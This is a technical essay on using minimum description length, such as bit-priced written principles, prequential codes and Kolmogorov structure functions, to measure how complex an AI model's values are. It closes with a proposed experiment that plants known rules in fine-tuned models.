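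Alice sends the principles once, however many judgments they help to predict. When about 20% of predictions are wrong, removing one error saves about two bits, so a 40-bit principle has to remove about 20 errors to make up for its own length. That is two percentage points of accuracy in 1,000 judgments, but only 0.2 points in 10,000. Among the lengths in the table, the best is zero principles for up to about 340 judgments, one for up to about 1,000, five for up to about 3,100, ten for up to about 16,700, and thirty beyond that. Comparing two models by their best length therefore requires using the same number of judgments for both.

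The total length is a poor measure of how complicated a model's values are, because it includes noise. If a model departs from its usual answer at random 10% of the time, the corrections take at least 469 bits per 1,000 judgments, however good the rules are. An inconsistent model with one simple rule could therefore need more bits in total than a consistent model with ten rules. The length of the rules alone is a better candidate, although it also depends on the number of judgments.

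The message without rules is also shorter when one answer is more common. If a model refuses 10% of requests, Alice can send 1,000 answers in about 469 bits by marking only the refusals. A list that predicts 90% of that model's answers may therefore save no bits.

In a two-part code, accuracy is measured on the judgments that Alice sends, even if she used them to find the rules. Counting the bits needed to send the rules guards against overfitting, as a held-out test would. By this standard, long lists need a lot of data. In Clifford and colleagues' tests on human choices, a vote over 30 refined principles matched 70.2% of training pairs on average. For 520 pairs, the size of their AlpacaEval training set, that accuracy would shorten the corrections from 520 bits to 457. Sending thirty principles at 40 bits each would take 1,200 bits to save 63. The vote still beat chance on new pairs, so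 the list contained some real information, but 520 choices are too few to justify its length.

Cueva found a similar result for theories of how people behave in a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player can cooperate with or betray the other. Some theories only listed which choices were allowed. The best of these did well on an older measure, which is the share of observations a theory gets right minus the share of possible outcomes it allows. But describing the data with that theory took more bits than using no theory. Versions of the theories that gave each choice a probability did shorten the description.

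### Pricing written principles

The example assumed 40 bits per principle. To count the bits in real text, we need a code that gives some sentences short descriptions and others long ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that at most $2^k$ rules can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. Choosing a code therefore amounts to choosing probabilities, and a rule with probability $2^{-40}$ takes 40 bits to describe.

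A language model supplies such probabilities for English, since it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The price of a principle with tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ is

$$L(\text{text}) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log_2 p(t_j\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})$$

Suppose a model gives "Prefer" a probability of 1/1,024 as the first word, then gives "the" 1/2, "shorter" 1/256, "answer" 1/4 and the full stop 1/2. Encoding the sentence takes 10 + 1 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 22 bits. If every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 were equally likely, the five tokens would take about 75 bits. Exceptions add bits because they add words, and unexpected exceptions add more than obvious ones.

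Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, priced prompts this way to explain why they work on new data. They studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, and priced the texts with the language model LLaMA-7B. If the texts cost $L$ nats in total and there are $n$ training cases, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

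$$\text{true error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{L+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}$$

For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, handwritten texts had a training error of 24.3% and a test error of 25.6%. The formula guaranteed an error of at most 31.9%. Treating all tokens as equally likely gave a weaker guarantee of at most 44.8%.

In the invented example with $\delta=0.05$, the formula guarantees that five principles have a true error below about 47% if they come from 1,000 judgments, and below about 29% if they come from 10,000. For thirty principles and 1,000 judgments, the limit is 80%, which is worse than guessing. The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that nobody trained the executor on the judgments.

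Short prompts also have little capacity to memorise training labels. When Akinwande and colleagues replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, accuracy fell on the training images as well as the test images, whereas an ordinary neural network can often memorise random labels. But the guarantee doesn't explain why CLIP has useful concepts for a prompt to select. A principle list has the same limitation, because its length in bits doesn't include what the executor has already learned.

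Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, report the lengths in bits of real one-sentence rules. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the rules to identify hate speech, and the researchers scored them against human labels. "Does this input contain hate speech?" took 57 bits when the model used to calculate lengths had no context, and 39 bits when it was given the context that the task was hate speech detection. With the same context, "Is this hate speech?" took 25 bits. A long rule listing race, religion and other characteristics, along with an intent to cause harm, took 120 bits.

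The long rule had the lowest training error, at 8.7%, but a test error of 14.1%. The 25-bit rule had a training error of 13.1% and a test error of 11.2%. The confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't strong evidence that the shorter rule was better, but the extra 95 bits brought no visible benefit on new comments.

Before seeing the judgments, Alice and Bob must agree on the context given to the language model that determines how many bits the principles take. Otherwise Alice could put her principles in the context and then send them using almost no bits. Madras and colleagues also tried a context tuned on data, which their theory accounts for by excluding that data from the calculation of the guarantee. Even with a fixed context, the bit counts depend on the choice of language model, and *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls this kind of choice potentially arbitrary.

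Lists need two smaller corrections. Bob has to know where the list ends, which takes about 8 bits for ten principles and 10 for thirty with the whole-number code that *SEQRET* (Siji and Mian, 2025) uses. If the executor takes a majority vote, the order of the principles doesn't matter, but encoding them as text still uses bits to specify it. Thirty principles can be ordered in about $2^{108}$ ways, so the bit count for the text can be up to 108 bits too high.

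### Pricing trees and logical rules

To send a decision tree, Alice states whether each node is a split or a leaf, which feature each split uses, and which answer each leaf predicts. A tree with seven splits has eight leaves. If there are 50 yes-or-no features to choose from, the price is

$$15 + 7\log_2 50 + 8\approx 63\text{ bits}$$

Marking the nodes takes 15 bits, each of the seven feature choices takes about 5.6 bits, and each leaf takes one bit. A split on a number such as age would also require encoding the cut-off, which adds six bits if there are 64 possible cut-offs.

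The same method gives a principled way to prune the earlier refusal tree, which had 100 requests and three features. Without a tree, encoding which 40 requests were refused takes about 97 bits. Splitting on whether the topic can injure people takes about 7 bits and leaves 20 errors, for a total of 79 bits including those needed to encode the errors. The second split, on prevention or treatment, increases the tree to 11 bits but leaves only 12 errors, which reduces the total to 64. The split on violent words would add another 4.6 bits and remove no errors, so it should be pruned.

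That last result changes if each leaf contains a refusal rate instead of a single prediction. The split on violent words divided harmless topics into a group with a 20% refusal rate and a group with a rate of about 3%. Using these rates would save 2.7 bits over 100 requests, still fewer than the split takes to encode. Over 1,000 requests in the same proportions, it would save 27 bits, enough to encode the split and the extra rate, which takes only a few bits. Using a code based on probabilities, we can therefore detect a regularity that never changes the most likely answer.

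For logical rules, *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) counts the bits for each choice separately. In its small example, the numbers 2 and 5 belong to an unknown category and 3 does not, and the proposed rule is "the number is prime". Naming the property takes 2 bits, because 4 of the 16 known facts are about primes. Stating how reliable the rule is takes 6.5 bits, and stating how many examples it covers takes 3.6. Identifying the three examples and their labels takes another 5.4 bits, for a total of 17.5. Picking out three of the ten possible numbers and labelling them directly would take only about 10 bits, so three examples are far too few to justify even this simple rule.

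Sharma and colleagues compared their score with an older one that adds the number of conditions in the rules to the number of errors. The older score gives every condition and every error the same weight. When errors are measured in bits, each one counts for more as errors become rarer. Marking each error takes about 3.6 bits if 200 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and about 7 bits if only 20 are.

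Some codes also use fewer bits for repeated content. Siji and Mian, who look for rules in sequences of events, first encode the patterns that appear in the rules and then encode each rule by referring to them. If two principles both applied "when the user is grieving", a code like this would spell out that condition in full only once.

### Learning the rules from earlier judgments

Alice can also let Bob work out the rules from the judgments, so that she never has to send them. In a *prequential code* (short for "predictive sequential"), Alice sends the first batch of judgments, and both fit rules to it using the same learning method. They use those rules to predict the second batch, which Alice sends in as few bits as the predictions allow. Then they refit the rules and repeat with the next batch. A judgment that the current rules gave a probability of $q$ takes $-\log_2 q$ bits.

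Suppose this produces the following results for 1,000 judgments, and the stated probabilities match the actual accuracy.

| Judgments | Accuracy before learning from them | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 70% | 88 |
| 201–500 | 75% | 243 |
| 501–1,000 | 80% | 361 |

The total is 792 bits. Suppose the final rules match 83% of these judgments. If Bob had known those rules from the start, he would have needed 658 bits. The difference of about 135 bits is called the *regret*, and it reflects what he had to learn along the way.

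*Excess description length* compares the total with performance on new cases instead. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define it as

$$\text{EDL} = L_{\text{preq}} - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

where $L_{\text{preq}}$ is the length of the prequential code, $n$ is the number of training cases, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number of bits per new case after training. If the final rules in the example are right about 81% of new judgments, new cases cost about 0.70 bits each, so the excess description length is about 91 bits. The other 44 bits of regret come from the final rules fitting the training judgments better than new ones.

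Donoway and colleagues developed the measure to study whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or brings out an ability it already had. They prove that the measure is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make predictions on new cases worse. For random labels it averages zero, because nothing learned from them helps with new cases. Researchers measuring a model's values can therefore check their method by shuffling the judgments and repeating the calculation, which should give a result close to zero.

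Their results also show why the number is hard to interpret as the complexity of a set of values. It depends on the learning method, so two discoverers could produce different numbers for the same target model. It also gives little weight to rare situations. A rule that saves one bit in each case it applies to, but applies to only 1% of cases, improves predictions by an average of 0.01 bits per case overall, even if those rare cases are medical emergencies.

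A learner that already knows many value systems may need very few bits to recognise one of them. If it considers 1,024 systems equally likely, ten well-chosen yes-or-no judgments could be enough to identify the right one. Ten such judgments contain at most ten bits, so excess description length, which measures what the learner still had to find out, would be ten bits or less, no matter how complicated the system is.

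*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a closely related measure, *epiplexity*, as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within a limit on computation. The rest of the description counts as randomness for an observer with that much computing power. For example, if a judge picked its answers with a short but cryptographically secure program, the shortest possible description would be tiny, but any feasible search for rules would find only noise.

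Finzi and colleagues suggest estimating epiplexity roughly as the area under the training curve and above its final level. In the table of batches, the corresponding area above the number of bits needed for new cases is the same 91 bits. This curve shows how predictions improve with more judgments. An accuracy-versus-length curve instead shows how they improve with more rules, and the area under it has no such meaning in bits.

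### What the regret proves about a trained network

Alice's prequential message never states the rules, so it isn't obvious that the regret measures their length. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a connection for neural networks. Under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least as large as the expected description length of the trained parameters:

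$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]\ \ge\ H(\theta\mid X)-H(\theta\mid X,Y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $X$ for the training inputs and $Y$ for their labels. The first term is the uncertainty about the parameters for someone who knows the inputs and the training method but not the labels. The second is the uncertainty that remains once they also know the labels, which is zero if training involves no randomness. The right-hand side is therefore the number of bits that the labels contribute to the parameters.

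This description length is specific to the training method. It measures how surprising the final parameters are among those the method could have produced from the same inputs, not the length of a program or a list of principles. The proof also requires the network to give the actual training labels a high enough probability, which usually means fitting them almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues say that they cannot check this condition directly and that it doesn't hold when a network fits the labels badly. A short principle list that gets 17% of its training judgments wrong doesn't fit them nearly that well.

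They also derive limits on test error from the regret, but these limits are too weak to be useful. Suppose a network gets all $m$ training cases right and all $n$ test cases wrong. A random split of the same cases would put all the errors in the test set with probability $1/\binom{m+n}{n}$. The theorem excludes only outcomes less likely than a threshold, which is this probability multiplied by factors smaller than one. It therefore never excludes total failure on the test set, however small the regret is. The version for randomised training has the same problem.

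The experiments are more informative, though they tested only image classifiers and no language models. Across 540 networks trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, while an estimate of how much information the parameters held about the training data had a correlation of only 0.08. The relationship was similarly strong across 99 networks trained on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, apart from three that fitted so badly that their regret was negative. Some of this agreement is expected, because a prequential code scores every prediction on cases the network has not yet learned from, which is close to measuring test error directly.

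### The ideal form of the curve

In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a function that describes the best possible trade-off between rules and exceptions for a single set of data. Let $x$ be a record of judgments and let $S$ be a set of possible records that includes $x$. The *structure function* is

$$h_x(\alpha)=\min_{S}\{\log_2|S| : x\in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\}$$

where $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of $S$. For a principle list, $S$ could be every record that differs from the list's predictions in at most 200 places. Describing $S$ then takes roughly the bits needed for the principles, and picking $x$ out of $S$ takes roughly the $N\cdot H(e)$ bits needed for the corrections. The structure function shows the fewest correction bits possible for each budget of rule bits.

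*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, works out the properties of this curve. The curve falls by at least about one bit for every bit added to the budget, because the extra bits can always describe individual judgments. It eventually reaches the line where rules and corrections together are as short as the shortest description of the whole record. The simplest model that reaches this line is the *minimal sufficient statistic*. It contains all the regularity in the record, and anything added to it describes noise.

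The same comparison applies to the invented example with 10,000 judgments. Going from one principle to five removes about ten correction bits for every bit added to the rules. Going from five to ten removes about three. Going from ten to thirty removes only 0.6, so Alice would use fewer bits by listing exceptions than by adding those twenty principles. They may still express something true about the model, but 10,000 judgments don't provide enough evidence to justify the bits needed to state them.

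*Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, by Vereshchagin and Vitányi, comes even closer to an accuracy-versus-length curve. For each error rate, they consider the shortest program whose output matches a given string of yes-or-no answers to within that rate. If the program can also read the cases, it is the shortest possible set of rules for that level of accuracy on those cases, though it doesn't have to predict new ones.

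Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that these ideal curves can take almost any shape. For nearly every curve that meets a few basic constraints, some record has a structure function close to it. Some records have a short model that captures all their regularity, while others need a long model because every short one fits badly. Two records of the same length can therefore have equally long shortest descriptions but very different curves, so neither the length of the shortest description nor a single point on the curve determines the rest of the curve.

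Like Kolmogorov complexity, the structure function is uncomputable, but a search can keep finding shorter descriptions. In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, De Rooij and Vitányi used ordinary data compressors as a substitute and removed noise from several kinds of data, though their searches were slow.

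## Testing whether the curve tracks the complexity of a model's values

Any list of rules, together with its exceptions, sets a limit on how complicated a record of judgments can be. Someone who has the cases, the list and the corrections can reproduce every judgment, so the shortest possible description is no longer than this one:

$$K(y\mid x,M)\ \le\ L(C)+N\,H(e)+c$$

Here $y$ is the record of $N$ judgments, $x$ is the cases, and $M$ is the executor that reads the list $C$. The right-hand side is the two-part code plus a constant $c$ for the decoding instructions, which are the same for every target model.

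In the invented example with 10,000 judgments, ten principles and their corrections took 6,977 bits, so those judgments need at most 6,977 bits for the same reader. This upper limit holds even if clumsy wording or a poor search makes it looser than necessary.

To rank two models by complexity, we also have to assume that the procedure overshoots the true minimum by similar amounts for both. Otherwise, it could describe model A's judgments in 7,000 bits and model B's in 8,000 even though the true minimum is 6,500 bits for A and 6,000 for B. The assumption is often plausible, especially for two stages in the training of one model. File compressors also overshoot by unknown amounts, but they still reliably make a thousand identical pages smaller than a thousand different ones.

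The guarantee covers the total length, not the length of the rules alone. If a search finds nothing useful, the shortest message contains no rules, so the rule length is zero, the same as for a model that answers by tossing a coin.

### How much the reader already knows

A very short constitution can guide training well. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether one idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a longer list. They worded it nine ways, for example as a question about which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. For each of 97,706 questions about traits such as a desire for power, a model with 175 billion parameters compared two answers using a randomly chosen version. The researchers then trained a scoring model on the model's choices.

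The researchers tested the scoring model on 500 pairs where four crowdworkers had agreed which answer was less harmful. It did better than a scoring model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also combined the new labels with human labels for helpfulness and used the resulting scores to train a chatbot. Crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as one trained on a constitution aimed at harmful behaviour.

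Nine short questions were enough because the 175-billion-parameter model had already learned something about what is good for people. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem. The model's interpretation determines what the principle means, and that interpretation depends on the training data and probably varies with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before deployment.

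A list used to train a model may also predict its judgments poorly. Someone who had read only the nine questions could easily have predicted that the trained chatbot would agree that "we should welcome immigrants into our country". When asked whether it would say this, the chatbot replied that AI systems should not express opinions on such issues. It was similarly neutral on nearly all of 133 sets of statements about personality, politics, ethics and other subjects.

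The size of the network also mattered. Kundu and colleagues trained scoring models of different sizes on the same labels. The smaller ones learned to recognise ordinary harmful answers fairly well, but only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, could recognise most of the subtler traits.

Two later papers on robots, *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), use "Do what is best for humanity" as a one-rule constitution for comparison. Both also turn the nine questions into a nine-rule constitution, so the same idea can count as one rule or nine. Measuring the text's length in bits would reduce that difference, but it still wouldn't count what the reader already knows.

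Even a small reader with 7 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about $1.1\times10^{11}$ bits. Ten principles at 40 bits each take 400 bits, so the omitted reader is about 280 million times as long as the list.

The limit on how much the choice of language matters, known as the *invariance theorem*, might seem to help. For general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$ and every record $y$,

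$$|K_U(y)-K_V(y)|\le c_{UV}$$

This holds because putting an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$, in front of the shortest program for $y$ in $V$ gives a program for $y$ in $U$. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on $y$, and the same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. For example, one could design a language that represents a chosen object by a single 0.

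Suppose that $V$ has the 7-billion-parameter reader built in and $U$ doesn't. An interpreter for $V$ has to include the reader or a way of recreating it, so the constant could be as large as $10^{11}$ bits. But either language can describe 10,000 yes-or-no judgments by listing them, which takes about 10,000 bits. The two lengths therefore can't differ by much more than that, and the theorem's bound isn't useful for a record of this size.

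The best reply is to use the same reader for every model. If the reader takes $R$ bits and the descriptions of two models' judgments take $L_A$ and $L_B$, then

$$(R+L_A)-(R+L_B)=L_A-L_B$$

and the huge number cancels. This works for comparisons, which are all that claims about training require. Nobody needs to know how many bits a model's values take in some absolute sense to find out whether they take fewer than last month.

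A different reader could still reverse the ranking. Suppose model A always picks the kinder answer and model B always picks the answer with more vowels. For a language model, the sentence about kindness may well take fewer bits because it is more likely. For a reader that can interpret only a simple programming language, counting vowels takes a line or two of code, while recognising kindness might take millions of bits.

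A fixed reader therefore measures how easily a model's judgments can be put into concepts the reader already has. A reader trained on human writing is a sensible choice for testing whether a person could learn to predict the model. It is less suitable for testing whether training favours simple values, because what is simple for the network may not be simple in English. Researchers can at least repeat the measurement with several readers, including a much smaller one, but agreement between large language models would be only modest evidence because they learn from much the same text.

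### When the search fails

A low curve may mean that the judgments are complicated, or that the discoverer can't put a simple pattern into words. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) studied this problem in *Beyond Prediction* using invented rules. Each case had seven or eight attributes rated low, medium or high. A hidden rule with up to four conditions, such as "the first attribute is at least medium and the fifth is at most medium", decided its label.

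The researchers showed four open models 100 or 200 labelled cases and asked them either to label new cases or to state the rule. They checked every alternative rule and found that the examples left only one possible rule in 47 of the 48 tests with 100 examples and in all 48 with 200, so the models had enough information.

When the models labelled new cases directly, their accuracy was between 0.67 and 0.83, depending on the model and the type of rule. The rules they stated had an accuracy of only 0.50 to 0.63, where guessing would score 0.50. Their main mistake was listing too many attributes as relevant. They listed between 6.6 and 7.5 on average, which was nearly all of them, and never identified exactly the right set. Anyone who took these rules at face value would have greatly overestimated the length of the patterns.

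Difficulty following rules doesn't explain the gap. Given the correct rule, the models applied it with 64% to 100% accuracy, depending on the model, the type of rule and the wording. Asking them to reason first or revise their answers didn't reliably improve the rules they stated.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 other rules, training it to state the rules and to label cases. On new rules of the same type, the share it stated correctly rose from 0% to 97%, and the accuracy of its direct predictions rose from 64% to 98%. A curve drawn with the fine-tuned model as the discoverer would have looked very different, even though the rules were no simpler.

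These experiments used artificial attributes instead of value judgments, and the four original models date from 2024 and January 2025. Current models would probably do better. ICAI also tests each principle on other cases before keeping it, so it would have rejected many of the rules that did no better than chance.

Comparisons between target models can still be valid with a weak discoverer if it is equally weak for every model, but Liu and colleagues' results suggest that it may not be. When told which attributes mattered, the models they tested recovered between 19% and 84% of the rules that joined conditions with "and", but none of those that used "or".

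"Or" rules and "and" rules need about the same number of bits. For example, "refuse if the request is violent or illegal" is the same rule as "answer if the request is not violent and not illegal". A procedure with this weakness would make a model that follows "or" rules look more complicated than an equally simple model that follows "and" rules.

Adding a horizontal line to the plot can help detect a failed search. The line marks the accuracy of a language model that sees the training judgments and predicts new ones directly, without writing any rules. If the model reaches 80% while the rules level off at 60%, the search has missed a pattern that a model can use. If both stop at 60%, the judgments may be hard to predict, or both methods may have missed something. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, direct predictions fell well short of 100% even though a perfect rule existed.

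### Different lists with the same accuracy

Two PRISM lists from Clifford and colleagues matched 65.7% and 66.0% of people's held-out choices but had little content in common. This is a serious problem for explaining those choices, because the lists' accuracy gives us no reason to believe one account over the other.

Having several equally good lists matters less for a measure of length, because different lists can take the same number of bits. Having many can even shorten the description slightly. If 1,024 lists of 400 bits each make exactly the same predictions, the sender doesn't need to specify which one to use, so a suitable code can save 10 bits.

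The PRISM example doesn't show that such lists have the same length, though, because Clifford and colleagues fixed every list at 30 principles. The two lists also had different discoverers, annotators and executors, so we can't tell how much of the similar accuracy came from the lists.

The two lists may also make different predictions. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 45% of pairs. Each list would then correctly predict some judgments that the other gets wrong, and the length of either one would be a poor estimate of how long a full description needs to be.

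Combining the lists and testing the combined list on new cases would help. If accuracy clearly rises, each list was incomplete. If it doesn't, the two may describe the same pattern in different words, or the executor may not use the longer list well.

Researchers should therefore run the search several times on each model and compare the bits needed to reach the same accuracy. The shortest total description gives the best upper limit on that number, and the spread between runs helps show whether a difference between models is meaningful. If ten searches on one model return lists of 300 to 900 bits, a 200-bit difference between two models is weak evidence that their values differ in complexity. Researchers should also run the same number of searches on every model, because extra searches make finding a short list more likely.

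### Judgments and goals

Even a perfect description of a model's judgments may not reveal what it values. A model that keeps choosing flattering falsehoods may value flattery, or it may value truth but be bad at noticing falsehoods that come with praise. The principle "Prefer the answer that flatters the user" has the same length and makes the same predictions in both cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann analysed this problem in a general form. They describe an agent by two things. A *reward function* $R$ assigns a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. A *planner* $p$ turns that reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the agent's *policy* $\pi$, which specifies what it does in every situation:

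$$\pi=p(R)$$

We can't work out the reward function even if we know the entire policy $\pi$ and further observation would add nothing. For any reward function $R$, there is a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of $R$.

It is natural to respond with Occam's razor and choose the pair of planner and reward function with the shortest description. But Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that are useless as explanations and nearly as short as possible:

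- The agent wants nothing, and its planner simply carries out $\pi$.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and its planner maximises immediate reward.
- The agent gets a reward of –1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes, and its planner minimises immediate reward.

Each pair adds only a few instructions to a description of $\pi$. No pair that fits can be much shorter than $\pi$ itself, because running its planner on its reward function produces $\pi$:

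$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c$$

The three useless pairs are therefore within a small constant of the minimum, provided that the language can express a few basic operations briefly.

A similar trick works on any sensible explanation. If $(p,R)$ fits, so does $(-p,-R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that responds to each reward function as $p$ would to its negative. Describing a model as competently seeking the truth therefore takes almost the same length as describing it as wanting falsehoods and always getting the opposite of what it wants.

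Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the shortest ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify each bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this but don't prove it, and it is open to doubt. If real goals and biases produce the behaviour, describing them might also be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. Physicists can likewise invent absurd combinations of laws and starting conditions that fit every observation, but they still prefer simple laws.

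The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss because whether it is longer than the sensible one depends on the language they are written in. If the language has "maximise" built in, the reversed explanation seems to need a couple of extra minus signs, which would make it slightly longer, but if "minimise" is built in instead, the extra signs can end up in the sensible explanation.

Extra assumptions can help resolve this ambiguity. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, because the reversed explanation fits every task, so they also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that researchers know its reward function on some tasks.

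Shah and colleagues tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning how an agent plans could give better estimates of its rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, they had to use a neural network as the planner, and the errors this introduced outweighed the method's benefit.

Language models allow a simpler version of the second assumption. Researchers can tell a model to pick the true statement from a pair and see whether it recognises the relevant falsehoods. They can also correct its mistake and repeat the original question. A model that valued truth but had been fooled should then change its choice, while one that values flattery should probably keep it.

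This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because their policy already covers situations where someone corrects the agent. The test works only if we assume that a correction changes the model's beliefs and not its values. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, meaning that observation alone can't establish them, and argue that people also need them to understand each other. The assumption seems reasonable if the correction is plainly factual.

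Someone could also ignore goals and measure only the judgments, since these are what users encounter. That is consistent, but the resulting number can't support claims about goals. A chess program has a very simple goal, yet a list of rules that predicted its moves would be enormous. Conversely, a model could have a short list even if it cared about hundreds of things that never came up in the test cases.

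The difference matters for the claim that values become simpler during training. Suppose a model always tries to choose the more accurate answer but knows few facts at first. It succeeds in 70% of pairs early in training and 95% later. The rule "prefer the more accurate answer" will predict its judgments much better at the later stage, so the curve will rise even though the model's goal never changed. To avoid this, researchers could use only pairs where the model can identify the more accurate answer at both stages.

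### An experiment with planted rules

Researchers could test how much these problems matter by training models on known rules and checking whether the measured lengths follow the true lengths. Sovrano planted triggers in models' instructions, and Findeis and colleagues planted three rules in a set of labels, but neither tested whether measured length rises steadily with the number of planted rules.

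The experiment could use pairs of answers to questions on 30 topics. The answers in each pair would differ on eight features that a program can check, such as being shorter, having a numbered list, or recommending an expert. A coin toss would decide which answer gets each feature. Each planted rule would be to prefer or avoid one feature. That gives 16 possible rules, so a randomly chosen rule takes 4 bits to specify.

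A model with one rule would follow it on every topic. A model with three rules would have one for each block of ten topics, a model with ten would have one for each block of three, and a model with 30 would have one for each topic. The blocks would be known in advance. The table shows the accuracy of a list that contains some of the correct rules, with guesses on the topics those rules don't cover.

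| Planted rules | Bits planted | 1 rule found (%) | 3 found (%) | 10 found (%) | 30 found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 12 | 67 | 100 | – | – |
| 10 | 40 | 55 | 65 | 100 | – |
| 30 | 120 | 52 | 55 | 67 | 100 |

Each rule needs an equal share of the cases. If the rules formed a priority order and each applied to a random 30% of pairs, the first ten would settle 97% of them, so a model with 30 rules would behave almost exactly like one with ten. Giving the rules separate topics also prevents conflicts between them, so a majority vote and a priority order would make the same predictions.

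Random rules provide a lower limit as well as an upper one, because no code that identifies them can average fewer than 4, 12, 40 and 120 bits. Two topics may get the same rule by chance, which is a reason to compare bits instead of counting sentences.

The test would need at least ten models of each size, all trained from the same starting model and each with newly drawn rules. With only one model of each size, even a worthless measure would put all four in the right order by chance one time in 24. Before starting the search, researchers should check that each model follows its planted rules on new pairs, because some of Sovrano's models followed theirs only loosely.

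The next step would be to search for rules in 10,000 judgments from each model, using the same discoverer, annotator, executor, search budget and method of measuring the length of text in bits. The people running the search wouldn't know how many rules each model had. A sample of 1,000 would be too small, because each rule in the 30-rule models would cover about 33 pairs and save at most about 33 bits, fewer than a 40-bit sentence stating the rule would add.

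The code should also handle corrections separately for pairs that a rule covers and pairs that no rule covers. Otherwise the first correct rule for a 30-rule model would lower the overall error rate only from 50% to 48.3%. This would save about 8 bits in 10,000 judgments, and a search that adds one rule at a time might stop immediately.

As a control, researchers would repeat the search on shuffled judgments, which should yield almost no rules. If the search found 100 bits of rules in the shuffled judgments, finding 120 bits in the real ones would mean very little.

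They would also change the pool of cases. Making some topics five times as common as others and having a different model write the answers shouldn't change the order of the four groups. Keeping only the first ten topics should change the lengths, because the models would then be using rules worth 4, 4, 16 and 40 bits. The procedure should therefore no longer distinguish one planted rule from three.

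Researchers should repeat the whole measurement with another reader, preferably a much smaller one. They could also give some models rules about kindness or fairness, instead of rules about features that a program can check, to see how much the reader's own concepts shorten the list.

A further test could distinguish a model's goals from its factual errors. Researchers would teach one model that a dangerous fictional drug is safe and train it to recommend safe drugs. They would teach another model that the drug is dangerous and train it to recommend the drug anyway. Both models would recommend the drug, so the same short rule would predict their choices. Telling both models that the drug is dangerous should change only the first model's choices.

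The results would support the proxy if the measured rule length rose with the planted bits, with little overlap between the four groups. The shuffled judgments would also have to give lengths near zero, and the groups' ranking would have to stay the same with a new reader and a new mix of topics. The lengths wouldn't have to equal the planted bits. If English sentences took 40 bits to express each 4-bit rule, every length would be ten times too long, but the ranking wouldn't change.

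The test would count against the curve as a measure of complexity if results for the 10-rule and 30-rule models overlapped heavily, if a different reader changed the order of the models, or if list length depended more on how reliably a model followed its rules than on how many it had. A procedure that could separate one rule from 30 but not three from ten might still detect a large simplification during training. Real models may not follow separate rules, so researchers should then plant a weighted score or a single broad aim and check that the procedure doesn't count it as dozens of rules.
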